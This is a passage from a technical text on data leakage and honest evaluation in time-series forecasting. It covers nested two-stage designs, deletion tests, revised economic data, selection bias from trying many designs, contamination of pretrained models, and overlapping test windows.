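Some base models forecast several days ahead directly, with a separate model for each distance. The seven-day model learns from rows that pair the information available on day t with demand on day t + 7. At origin T, that demand exists only if t + 7 is no later than T. For a model that forecasts h periods ahead, the rule is therefore:

**t ≤ T − h**

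At the first London origin, day 168, this gives:

| Days ahead, h | Last training row | Outcome of that row | Day to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 167 | day 168 | day 169 |
| 3 | day 165 | day 168 | day 171 |
| 7 | day 161 | day 168 | day 175 |

The rows for days 162–167 look complete in a historical dataset because their outcomes are already recorded, so a program that selects every row dated before day 168 will include them. For the seven-day model, those outcomes are the demand on days 169–174, six of the seven test days, so the outer score will be too good. The same rule applies in each inner window, so at the inner origin of day 140, the seven-day model's last training row is day 133.

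The London base models don't have this problem. SARIMA and exponential smoothing learn how each period follows from earlier ones and forecast step by step, so they can use all the data up to the origin. The rule does apply to the second-stage learner, because each of its rows has an origin and a later outcome. In London, the last validation week ends exactly at the outer origin, so every outcome is available. If the firm needs two days to settle its figures, the last row the seven-day model can use at day 168 is day 159.

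A row's date stamp may not show when its outcome became available. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for networks that change over time, gives every outcome a query time, as of which a model has to predict it, and an availability time, when the last event that counts towards it has happened. For example, a dataset might stamp total demand for a week with the Monday on which the week begins. Selecting training rows by this stamp would include totals for weeks that had barely started, so rows should be selected by availability time.

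A common safeguard is to place each validation fold after its fitting rows in time, as *4Cast Lab* (2026), an open-source forecasting app, does. With direct forecasts, each row has a forecast origin and a later outcome date, so the evaluator must also check that the last outcome in the fitting rows comes no later than the first forecast origin in the validation fold. Financial researchers call the removal of fitting rows that fail this check *purging*.

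*Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) measures how much a second-stage learner's test results can be inflated by training on outcomes that have not yet been observed. It studies methods that add a small corrector to a trained forecasting model and update only the corrector as outcomes arrive. The model issues a new 24-step forecast at every step. In an older test design, the corrector can use all 24 outcomes of a forecast one step after the model issues it, when only one of them has occurred. The next forecast covers 23 of the same 24 periods, so the corrector has already trained on most of the outcomes used to test it.

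One of the correctors adjusts for a running average of recent errors. On hourly data from electricity transformers, with a neural network as the forecasting model, its squared error rose 110%, from about 0.63 to 1.32, when it had to wait for the outcomes. Repeating the last value gave an error of 1.12. The leak therefore made the corrector look much better than this simple forecast when it was actually worse.

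The leak can also change which method looks best, because methods that rely on the latest outcomes gain most from having them too early. On another transformer dataset, waiting until the outcomes were available raised the error by 6 to 8% for one corrector and for a combination of several that adapt at different speeds, but by 76% for a corrector that quickly discounts old data. Fentazi and colleagues trained their forecasting models on only a quarter of each record, which left the correctors a lot to improve. A firm with well-fitted base models would probably find a smaller effect.

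Reporting delays beyond the horizon also affect how well the second stage performs. In a test with a better-trained network on the hourly transformer data, the combined corrector was about as accurate as no correction when outcomes arrived after 24 steps, but significantly worse when they arrived after 48 or 96. A firm that ignores its reporting delay in the evaluation could therefore adopt a second stage that makes its forecasts less accurate.

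A learner with one row per day can use each row as its outcome arrives, without waiting for the rest of the week, but a network that forecasts all seven days at once has an incomplete target until the week ends. *Unmix Drift* (2026) describes methods that update on partial targets, sometimes filling in the missing part with provisional values, and update again when the full target arrives.

### Cutting sequences before splitting the data

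Many neural networks train on sequences, such as ten days of inputs followed by the outcome to forecast. If a program cuts the record into sequences before splitting them into training and test sets, some training sequences can contain days from the test period. Splitting the record first and then cutting sequences within each part avoids this overlap.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, compared the two methods on 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017. They used an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The table shows how much lower the error was when they cut the sequences before splitting the data, as a percentage of the error when they split first. The lag is the number of days ahead.

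| Input days | Lag | Split 80/20 | Split 70/10/20 | 10-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 2 | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

With simple splits in time order, the understatement was never more than 5%. With 10-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the record in turn, it reached 20.5%. Albelali and Ahmed conclude that cross-validation is the most vulnerable design and that longer lags and shorter inputs raise the risk. The results for lags fit this, but those for input length do not, because under cross-validation with a one-day lag, seven input days produced the largest effect.

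Leakage may not have caused the whole 20%. In each fold, only 10 to 12 of about 1,300 training sequences contain days from the test block, which seems too few to cut the error by a fifth. At a lag of two days, the standard deviation of the error over repeated clean runs was 0.47, larger than the 0.40 difference between the two methods. With cutting first, the network forecast two days ahead more accurately than one day ahead (errors of 1.68 and 1.86), which is implausible for temperatures. In the 80/20 split, no training sequence contains a test day, so the differences in that column probably come from chance and differences in the samples.

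The two methods differ in more than leakage. A cross-validation test block has about 146 days. When the program cuts sequences inside the block, the first ten days cannot be outcomes because they lack a full set of inputs, so the two errors cover different days. The training data for a middle fold are also in two pieces with a gap between them. If the program joins the pieces before cutting, some sequences will pair inputs from before the gap with an outcome about five months later.

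Even the clean version of the cross-validation does not test forecasting, because it uses later data to train the models that predict nine of its ten blocks. Its error may therefore also be too low. The study covers one dataset and one type of network, so its figure of 20.5% is better treated as a warning than as an estimate of the mistake's usual effect.

Albelali and Ahmed recommend splitting the record before cutting it into sequences, but this does not work with short windows. A London validation set has seven days, too few to hold a sequence with ten input days. Splitting first is also stricter than necessary, because on Sunday evening Stuart has the previous ten days' demand and can use it as input. The program can cut sequences from the whole record as long as it sorts them into sets by the dates of their inputs and outcomes.

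For example, a network might take ten days of inputs and forecast the next seven. If the outer origin is day 168, the last training sequence runs from day 152 to day 168, and the inputs for the forecast run from day 159 to day 168. Sequences that start on days 153–158 include outcomes from the test week, so the program has to drop them from the training set. If it assigned sequences to the training set by their first day, it would keep them, and the outer score would be too good.

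### Changing stored forecasts later

Reusing a stored base forecast is safe if the store keeps the forecast as the model first issued it. Recomputing the stored forecasts can leak information about later outcomes into them. Suppose that on day 301 an analyst finds that different limits on the SARIMA search would have worked better so far, changes them and recomputes all the stored forecasts. The analyst chose the new limits after seeing the outcomes of the first 19 test weeks, so only the other 12 are a fair test of them. Checking the dates would not reveal the problem, because each new fit still uses only data up to its own origin.

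If the analyst instead recomputes only the validation forecasts and leaves the test forecasts unchanged, the learner trains on forecasts made with the new limits but corrects forecasts made with the old ones. This mismatch does not make the outer score misleadingly good, and may make it worse.

Leakage can also occur when a base model is added partway through. A model added on day 301 has no forecasts for the 24 weekly origins from day 140 to day 301. The correct solution is to fit it at each of these origins, using only the data up to that origin. Fitting it once to all the data is quicker, but its values for the earlier weeks would then be fitted values, not forecasts.

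Systems with a third stage have a similar problem. Bosch and colleagues finish by retraining their second-stage learners on every validation window, including the last one, which they also use to train the third stage. If the program replaces the stored forecasts for that window with the retrained learners' predictions, any later refit of the third stage will use fitted values.

The safest store only accepts additions, so a change of settings creates new entries beside the old ones. A *hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do, helps to check this. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tests stock-trading programs that use language models on market data in files that never change, and each run records the hashes of its files. Fentazi and colleagues store their results under a hash of the settings. With both hashes, an evaluator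 can tell whether a stored forecast came from a particular set of data and settings, but not whether these were available at the forecast's origin. Each entry therefore also needs the date on which someone chose the settings, which should be no later than that origin.

### Training one model on series that end on different dates

Evaluators of global models often hold out the last H observations of each series as its test set. This works if all the series end on the same date. Otherwise, the training data for one series can run past the origin of another. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, give the example of a model trained on Germany's DAX stock index through the COVID-19 crash. If the model then forecasts the American S&P 500 over the same weeks, it can reproduce the crash because it learned the shape from the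 DAX. This makes the outer score too good, even though the model never trained on the S&P 500's test data.

Entrants in the M4 competition had to forecast the next 14 days of 4,227 daily series, and the organizers did not publish the series' dates until afterwards. In *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020) describe how they compared the last 14 days of each series with every 14-day stretch in the collection. If they found an almost perfect correlation, they rescaled the 14 days after the matching stretch and used them as the forecast. They did this for 518 series, and the error there was 9% of the error from repeating the last value. Over all the daily series, it cut their relative error from 0.995 to 0.903.

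Not all of this gain came from future data. When the organizers published the dates, Ingel and colleagues examined 1,004 close matches over longer stretches. Only 23 were between different series over the same dates, which clearly leak future data. In another 767, the dates differed, and whether these are leaks depends on which series came first. Ingel and colleagues also found faults in the data, including series that repeat themselves and start dates that may be wrong. The case shows that a collection of series can reveal its own test data, but not how often misaligned dates are the cause.

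An evaluator can search for such matches before a test with *tsdataleaks* (2024), a software package that looks for stretches in a collection that reveal another series' test period. In the yearly data of the first M-Competition, it found seven matches, three of which could have helped an entrant win.

Hewamalage and colleagues note that in real applications the series are usually aligned, so this leak is mainly a problem in competitions. But a two-stage system can create it even when each base model is fitted to a single series. Suppose the London program fails for one area on Sunday, and someone reruns it on Monday night with Monday's demand included. That area's forecast now reflects Monday's weather, and the forests for all 117 areas use it as an input. The outer score could be too good for every area, even though the base forecasts for the other 116 were made without Monday's data.

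To prevent this, the program should cut every series at the same moment, before any model receives the data, and then check the latest timestamp in each series. If the series come from different time zones, the cut has to be an exact time rather than a date, because Sunday usually ends in New York five hours after it ends in London.

### The deletion test

An evaluator can check for many of these leaks without reading the code. If a forecast uses only information available at its origin, deleting everything later cannot change it. The test has four steps:

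1. Run the evaluation as usual and save every forecast before rounding.
2. Choose an origin and make a copy of the data without anything that became available after it. Keep facts about the future that were known at the time, such as holiday dates.
3. Start with an empty store and recompute the forecasts from that origin, using the same software and random seeds.
4. Compare them with the saved forecasts. They must be identical.

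The store has to be empty because otherwise the program might return the saved forecasts. The saved forecasts must be unrounded because rounding would hide a leak that moves a forecast from 3.2 to 3.4 deliveries.

The evaluator should test the inner origins too. If inner window 1 wrongly used days 141–147 to forecast those same days, deleting everything after day 140 would expose the mistake, but deleting everything after day 168 would not, because the forecasts would still match. London has 35 different origins, from day 140 to day 378. At 30 of them the program fits each base model twice, once on 140 days for an inner window and once on 168 days for the final forecast. Testing all 35 origins therefore takes 65 fits per series for each base model, the same number as the evaluation itself when it reuses fits.

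The cuts have to fall exactly at the origins. Suppose that a program with a Sunday origin reads Monday's demand. If the evaluator deletes only the data after Wednesday, Monday's demand is still there, so the forecasts match and the leak goes undetected. Wang planted 48 leaks in a test of this kind on trading programs that make a decision every fifth day. The test caught all of them when the cuts fell on decision days. With cuts at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

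Wang replaces the later data with random values instead of deleting them. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), which checks formulas for ranking stocks, uses both deletion and random replacement. Deleting the later data can reveal mistakes that depend on the length of the record. For example, looking back 200 days from day 150 gives a negative position, which some programming tools count back from the end of the record, so they return a value from the future.

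Some models' results cannot be expected to match exactly. Fentazi and colleagues' results agreed across three computers only to within 0.0001. An evaluator who allows for such differences will also miss leaks that change the results by less than the allowance.

A system can match at every tested origin and still leak. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, tried a similar test, which alters later data at selected dates, on 33 programs with planted leaks, and it missed 18. Some of the missed leaks occurred between the tested dates. Others depended only on which side of a threshold a future value fell, and the altered value fell on the same side as the original. Fonseca designed the programs to defeat such tests, so the miss rate is weak evidence of how the tests perform on ordinary forecasting code. Fonseca's alternative, which examines a program's steps without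 running them, caught all 33 leaks but also rejected 15 of 20 programs that had none.

The deletion test also cannot detect leaks that are the same in both runs. This happens if an analyst chose the base models after seeing the whole record, if a pretrained model learned from the test period, or if the firm corrected a demand figure months after the date it carries. If the dates are wrong, as they may be for some of the contest series, the evaluator will delete the wrong rows. And if the evaluator trains and judges the learner on the same validation weeks, the inner score will be too good, but the forecasts will still match because all the data involved come from before the outer origin.

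## Leakage from preprocessing, tuning, revised data and pretrained models

Later information can leak into the forecasts even when the evaluator places every window correctly, for example if they process the whole record before cutting it into windows. Corrected data, the analyst's own choices and pretrained models can also leak information from outside the windows, and the deletion test misses these leaks.

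### Processing steps fitted on the whole record

Many models need *scaled* data. Scaling subtracts the series' average and divides by its standard deviation, so that large and small series become comparable. Both numbers are estimates, so they should come only from data up to the origin.

Suppose demand in one area averages 100 deliveries a day for 168 days, with independent daily variation of standard deviation 10. The average then jumps to 160 for the next 168 days. The origin is day 168, when demand is exactly 100. A base model with no intercept forecasts each day's scaled demand as a fixed multiple of the previous day's. The forecaster estimates the multiple by least squares on days 1–168.

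| Data used to fit the scaler | Average subtracted | Estimated multiple | Forecast for day 169 | Day 171 | Day 175 | Average error over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–168 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Days 1–336 | 130 | 0.9 | 103 | 108 | 116 | 50 |

In the second row, the program subtracts an average of 130, which is about 30 above demand in the estimation set. The best multiple is then 30²/(30² + 10²) = 0.9, so each step moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards 130. The average includes 168 days of future demand, so the forecast starts to rise before anyone could have known about the jump, and the error falls by a sixth.

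Least squares with an intercept would give the same forecast whatever average the program subtracted. The same is not guaranteed for neural networks or for regressions that penalize large coefficients. Rescaling does not affect the London forests, because a threshold on a rescaled column divides the rows into the same groups.

Decomposition can leak much more than scaling. Empirical mode decomposition splits a series into fast and slow waves, and the slow waves at any date depend on values before and after it. Hewamalage and colleagues tested it on a simulated random walk, a series whose changes are pure chance, so no method can beat repeating the last value. They forecast the waves with random forests and the remainder with ARIMA, 20 steps ahead from each of 50 origins. Repeating the last value gave an error of 3.46. The method's error was 5.65, or 63% higher, when they decomposed the data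 afresh at each origin. It was 3.12, or 10% lower, when they decomposed the whole series once, because future values leaked into the forecasts.

Based on the experiment, an evaluator can check any forecasting program with little effort by running it, from raw data to final score, on a simulated random walk. If its forecasts clearly beat simply repeating the last value, the evaluator can look for a leak.

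Filling gaps can also leak future values into a model's inputs. If the firm in the scaling example had no figure for day 168, interpolating between 100 on day 167 and 160 on day 169 would give 130. A base model that repeats the last value would then forecast 130 for day 169, with an error of 30 instead of the 60 it would get from repeating day 167's value. The method in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* carries only earlier values forward and marks the gap in a separate column.

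Choosing inputs from the data can also cause leakage. If an analyst ranked London's 408 base forecasts by their correlation with demand over all 385 days and kept the best 138, data from the test weeks would have influenced which columns every forest used. The program has to repeat the ranking at each origin, using only the data available then.

In a nested design, preprocessing should be fitted separately at each inner origin as well as each outer one. Suppose the program fits one scaler at the outer origin of day 168 and uses it in all four inner windows. The base forecasts for days 141–147 then depend on demand up to day 168, which is a leak within the validation data. The scaler also changes at every outer step, so the evaluator can't reuse base forecasts exactly from one step to the next.

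Users of macroforecast, a software package for economic forecasting, can choose which rows each processing step learns from. The options include the complete record, all rows available at each origin, the model's estimation set alone, and a fixed reference period. Using the complete record leaks future data into earlier forecasts, and a fixed period does the same for every forecast whose origin comes before the period ends. The documentation's example period runs from January 2000 to December 2019, so it suits only tests that start after 2019.

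### Inputs that existed only as forecasts

Historical files usually contain the weather that occurred, while a forecaster has only a weather forecast. The London system uses no weather data, but suppose an area averages 100 deliveries on dry days and 120 on rainy days, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 10. It rains on half of all days, and the week-ahead rain forecast is right 75% of the time.

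| Model | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No weather input | 14.1 |
| Trained and tested on observed rain | 10.0 |
| Trained on observed rain, then given rain forecasts | 14.1 |
| Trained on and given rain forecasts | 13.2 |

An evaluation with observed weather would give the result in the second row, which the firm can never achieve. When the firm feeds rain forecasts to a model trained on observed weather, the model does no better than one without weather, because it adds the full 20 deliveries whenever rain is forecast. A model trained on old rain forecasts learns to add only 10, since rain is 50 percentage points more likely after a forecast of rain than after a forecast of dry weather. The firm therefore needs an archive of weather forecasts as they were issued, at the same lead times as its own forecasts.

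Late publication can also cause leakage. A monthly economic figure usually appears some weeks after the month ends, so a forecast for next month may have to start from data two months old. The evaluator therefore has to select both inputs and training outcomes by the date they became available.

### Figures that change after publication

Even a figure that was available at the origin may have had a different value then. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, give the example of US economic growth in the first quarter of 2022, which was officially estimated at −1.4%, then −1.5%, then −1.6%. A file downloaded today and cut at the origin has the right dates, but its values include later corrections.

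ALFRED, an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, stores each published value with the date on which it became current. To reconstruct the data available at a forecast origin, the evaluator takes the latest value published by the origin date for each past month. Agyekum and Obese count about 13 versions of the payroll figure for an average month in the archive, and about two of the unemployment rate.

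A growth rate should be calculated from two values in the same version of the series. Statistical agencies sometimes move a series to a new base year, which changes all its levels, and dividing a new-base figure by an old-base one gives a meaningless growth rate. Agyekum and Obese report a 15.1 percentage point revision to annual GDP growth, which is far too large for an ordinary correction and probably comes from a change of base year.

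The effect of revisions on measured accuracy varies with the task. *Forecasting through the Rearview Mirror* (Ghysels, Horan and Moench, 2018) found that economic data predicted US government bond returns substantially less well with the figures available when each forecast would have been made than with the revised figures used in most earlier research. An earlier version of the study attributed much of the predictive information to revisions and publication delays. However, *Are bond returns predictable with real time macro data* (2023) reports significant out-of-sample forecasting power from real-time figures, using a different method of condensing them.

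Data revisions had little effect on forecast accuracy in Agyekum and Obese's study of US inflation. They ran eight models, from a random walk to gradient boosting, on both real-time and revised inputs, and made just over 200 forecasts at each of three horizons. Nearly all the differences in accuracy between the two sets of inputs were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is plausible because the consumer price index, which was both the target and a main input, hardly changes after publication. Revisions to annual inflation had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for payroll growth.

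Small differences can still change which model scores best. *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020) compares a set of economic models on real-time data and on final data cut off at each origin, and finds that the models rank differently on the two. To measure how much revisions matter for a particular system, an evaluator can run it on both kinds of data, keeping the origins, the months covered and the training rows the same, and compare the scores.

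Revisions also affect the training of both stages. *Forecasting* describes a common mismatch, in which a model is estimated mostly on heavily revised figures and then given fresh, barely revised ones. One remedy is to estimate the model on figures as they stood at each past date. In a two-stage system, stored base forecasts automatically give the learner training inputs based on such figures. A forecast stored in March used March's version of the data, and the one that the learner will correct today uses today's first estimates. A March forecast recomputed from corrected data would probably be more accurate than the forecasts the learner will receive.

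The evaluator must also decide which version of the outcome to score against. *MACROCAST* (2026), which evaluates a pretrained model on 123 US economic series, measures errors against the data released about six months after each target date. This avoids noisy first releases and changes made years later. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* proposes forecasting both the first published value and the value 180 days later. At every origin, a learner trained on these later values lacks the latest half-year of rows because their outcomes are not yet available. After a sudden change like the one in Bolton Central, such a learner would take more than six months to start adapting.

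Company data can change in the same way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many data services no longer report the original figures, so a test of a trading strategy on their data would use earnings that investors had not seen at the time.

### Choosing the design by its outer scores

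When the evaluator chooses Q, R, the inputs and the models at each origin from data up to that origin, those choices are part of the procedure, and the outer score measures how well they work. The London tuning rounds are an example. An evaluator could also try several values of Q and, at each origin, use the one with the lowest error over the test weeks so far. Leakage occurs if the evaluator instead runs the whole evaluation for each value and reports the best result.

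The best of several scores is biased upward because part of what makes it the best is luck. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated the bias for trading strategies. They used the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. If a strategy has no skill, its annual Sharpe ratio measured over one year is roughly a draw from a standard normal distribution. For the best of N independent draws, the expected value is approximately

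**(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))**

Here γ ≈ 0.577, e ≈ 2.718, and a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The best of ten worthless strategies has an expected ratio of 1.57, which many investors would consider high.

The formula applies to any score with normally distributed chance errors. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 London designs, combining five values of Q with four of R, and that all have a true WAPE of 0.2801 but chance moves each measured WAPE independently, with a standard deviation of 0.003.

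| Designs tried | Expected luck of the best, in standard deviations | Its expected WAPE | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.2754 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1.90 | 0.2744 | 2.0% |
| 45 | 2.24 | 0.2734 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 2.53 | 0.2725 | 2.7% |

These gains are all larger than the 0.6% that Rombouts and colleagues got from properly tuning the forest. The standard deviation of 0.003 is an assumption, and similar designs have much of the chance error in their scores in common, so the real bias could be smaller.

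Bailey and colleagues' simulation shows how much overlap between trading rules matters. They generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 rules that differed in the day of the month to trade, holding period, stop-loss and direction. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 over about four years, and a standard test put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%. The standard deviation of the measured ratio is half as large with four years of data as with one, so the best of 8,800 independent rules would have an expected ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1.27 is about what the best of 100 independent rules would give. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials from the correlations between the trials.

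In another simulation, they generated many random series and picked the one that performed best in its first half. The winners' Sharpe ratios were between 1.2 and 2.6 in the first half and averaged zero in the second. When they made the series tend to return to an average level, the winners' Sharpe ratios fell below zero in the second half. Forecasting designs could behave similarly. A very short estimation set might give the most accurate forecasts on Manchester's 2023 data because demand in Bolton Central collapsed, then do worse than longer sets in a calm year because its estimates are noisy.

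One remedy is to reserve a final period, such as London's last 11 test weeks, for a single test of the winning design. The designs are then compared on the first 20 weeks, using only the weeks that all of them cover, because designs with a longer history N start later. A score from 11 weeks is noisier than one from 31, but it has no selection bias as long as the evaluator uses those weeks only once. If the result is disappointing and the evaluator tries the second-best design, the last 11 weeks become part of the search.

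Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a researcher looked at the test data. Bailey and colleagues point to Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, on data that did not yet exist. A weaker safeguard is to write down the plan first. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (Wright, 2026) sets out such a plan for a nested evaluation of stock index futures, and it bars using the test data to choose any model or setting.

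The other remedy is to record every trial, including those the evaluator abandoned. An append-only store already keeps much of this record. Bailey and colleagues argue that nobody can judge how much of a result is luck without knowing the number of trials. They calculate that, for worthless strategies, five years of data allow at most 45 independent trials before the expected best Sharpe ratio reaches 1. Statistical tests that allow for a search over window lengths can correct part of the problem, but using them also requires knowing what the search covered.

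The choice of test datasets can also make a method look better than it is. Meyer and colleagues cite a study by Roque and colleagues, who found that choosing four suitable test datasets could make 46% of the models they compared look like the best.

### Base models that someone else has already trained

A *time-series foundation model* is trained in advance on a large collection of series and can then forecast a new series without any fitting. A two-stage system that uses one as its base model therefore doesn't need to refit it. But the estimation set no longer determines what the base model has learned. If a firm downloads a model trained on data up to 2025 and uses it to forecast from February 2023, the model has still learned from the two later years, even if its input is cut off at February 2023.

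Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish *parametric leakage*, through a pretrained model's parameters, from *feature leakage*, through its inputs. In a two-stage system, where a learner weights the models' forecasts, parametric leakage distorts the learner as well as the score. Suppose that, excluding unpredictable variation, a pretrained model's squared error is 50 on periods it trained on and 150 on later ones, while SARIMA's is 100 throughout. The two models' errors are independent, and the learner chooses the weights that minimize the error of their weighted average.

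| | Weight on the pretrained model | Error in the evaluation | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner trained on weeks the model had already learned from | 0.67 | 33 | 78 |
| Learner trained on later weeks | 0.40 | 60 | 60 |

The first evaluation makes the system look more than twice as accurate as it is. The firm also gets a worse system than it could have had, because the learner relies too heavily on the pretrained model.

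Meyer and colleagues report the size of the effect in real models. Aksu and colleagues trained two versions of a foundation model called Moirai, one on data that included 0.1% of the test data and one on data that included none. The contaminated version's average percentage error was lower by 4 percentage points for the smallest model, 13 for the middle and 34 for the largest. The two versions were also trained on different collections, and the published table repeats some figures under two datasets, so these differences are rough. The gap grows with model size, as one would expect if larger models memorize more.

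A model can benefit from leakage even if it never trains on the test series. In an experiment described by Meyer and colleagues, Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro using training data from other Madrid transport, such as buses and trains, but not the metro. The mean absolute error was 439 when the other series ended at the forecast origin and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through the test period.

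In a harder test, Meyer and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast the S&P 500 through the COVID-19 crash. Only seven of its 484 training series were relevant, all of them stock indices from other markets. When those indices ended in December 2019, the forecast error up to 1 May 2020 averaged 217 points over ten runs. When they extended to December 2020, the error averaged 190 points and was lower in eight of the ten runs. After 1 May, both versions had an error of about 108 points.

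Stuart's demand data are confidential, so a foundation model is unlikely to have trained on them. It could have trained on other series from London in the same months, such as weather or traffic. Citi Bike publishes its rental records, so a model could have trained on the New York data.

### What an audit can detect

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 foundation models and found 401 datasets. Only 6% of them had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. An Australian electricity dataset was used to train some models and to test others.

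This kind of audit can find a dataset that appears under the same name in both places, but it often misses one that has been renamed or altered. One popular dataset is a subset of the Australian electricity data, divided by 1,000 and given a different name. Another is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. Different datasets can also have matching descriptions. Two collections each contain a dataset on car rides with the same year and cited source, but one holds Uber's rides and the other holds Lyft's. The auditor therefore has to compare the values, allowing for changes of scale and frequency.

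Even a perfect comparison of datasets would miss some leaks, because a correlated series can carry the information, as the Madrid bus data did. An audit can therefore prove contamination but not rule it out. Another check is to compare the model's advantage over SARIMA before and after the model's release date. A sharp fall suggests contamination, though it could also happen because the later period suits SARIMA better.

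Language models raise the same problem when a system uses them to turn news into forecasts. Developers state a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a model is supposed to have no information, and evaluators often test on later events. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may still have information from after this date. OpenAI's GPT-4o model of August 2024 had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November 2023. They could not confirm that this was a leak, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting, and the model might have guessed the date.

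The release date is a safer limit, because the weights of a released version normally stay fixed, but later information can still reach the model through the standing instructions that a provider adds to each conversation, or through a search tool. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", restricted the results to January to September 2024, and got a page dated January that mentioned the organization's Nobel Peace Prize, announced that October. A search engine's ranking also reflects later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the pandemic. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that date filters are not enough for a credible test of past forecasts, and recommends searching saved copies of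 the web instead. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, saves 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses per question when it makes a forecast, so that it can rerun the test without later pages.

The choice of what to forecast can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a 2025 test includes only questions whose answers are already known, the answer must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way. Testing delivery forecasts only on areas that were still open at the end of the record is a similar mistake, because the forecasts are then never tested on a closure.

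### Testing on data newer than the model

Since audits cannot rule out contamination, Meyer and colleagues make test designers responsible for meeting two requirements. The test data must be new enough that no model could have trained on them, and every test observation must come after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. The second requirement deals with correlated series, because no series from before that date can record what happened after it. They suggest continually collecting new data, running frequent competitions on unreleased data, or generating artificial series. The M6 forecasting competition, for example, asked entrants to forecast financial prices that did not exist yet.

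In a two-stage system, the validation sets also have to be newer than the pretrained model, or the learner will give its forecasts too much weight. With London's design, the evaluator would need 35 new weeks of data, four to train the first learner and 31 to repeat the outer evaluation. The evaluator can still use older data as input to the pretrained model and to fit SARIMA.

The waiting time is a serious problem when developers release new models every few months. If a firm switches to a new version after 26 weeks, it will have at most 22 test weeks for the old version and none for the new one. Adding more series would not lengthen the test period. The firm could instead keep the old version until the new one has made live forecasts for enough weeks, then compare both on those weeks.

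## Testing differences in accuracy when windows overlap

Tuning the London forests lowered their error from 0.2801 to 0.2784. An improvement this small could be luck. A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that two methods are equally accurate. It gives a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 5%.

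London has 31 test weeks, so comparing any two methods gives 31 weekly differences in accuracy. If these differences tend to be similar in neighbouring weeks, their average is less precise than an average of 31 independent numbers. An evaluator who calculates the p-value as if they were independent will too often call the difference between two methods significant.

### What neighbouring windows have in common

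Neighbouring outer windows can overlap in the data used to fit the base models, the data used to train the second-stage learner, and the periods they forecast. The table shows the overlap between one outer window and the next.

| | London, weekly origins | Citi Bike, daily origins |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation data of the final base models | 161 of 168 days | 167 of 168 days |
| Training data of the second-stage learner | 21 of 28 days | 27 of 28 days |
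| Target periods | none | none |

The base models' mistakes persist because nearby origins share estimation data. An odd stretch of data that distorts SARIMA's coefficients at one origin will probably distort them at the next. In London, two origins share estimation data unless they are at least 24 weeks apart. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence*, compared a forecast of zero with the average of the last N observations. Even for one-step-ahead forecasts, the differences in squared error were correlated up to N − 1 steps apart. Each of these correlations is weak, but there are so many that they are hard to estimate.

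Shared training data have a similar effect on the second stage. If a rail strike disrupts demand for a week, that week is in the forests' training tables at the next four origins. It could make their forecasts worse at all four, so their advantage over SARIMA in one week may be correlated with their advantage up to three weeks later. Rombouts and colleagues report errors averaged over many weeks, so the strength of this correlation in London is unknown.

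Target periods overlap only when the outer step is shorter than the horizon. When they overlap, a single snowstorm raises the errors of several outer windows. Rombouts and colleagues avoid overlap in both designs, but many evaluators do not, and the effect can be large.

### How much information overlapping targets contain

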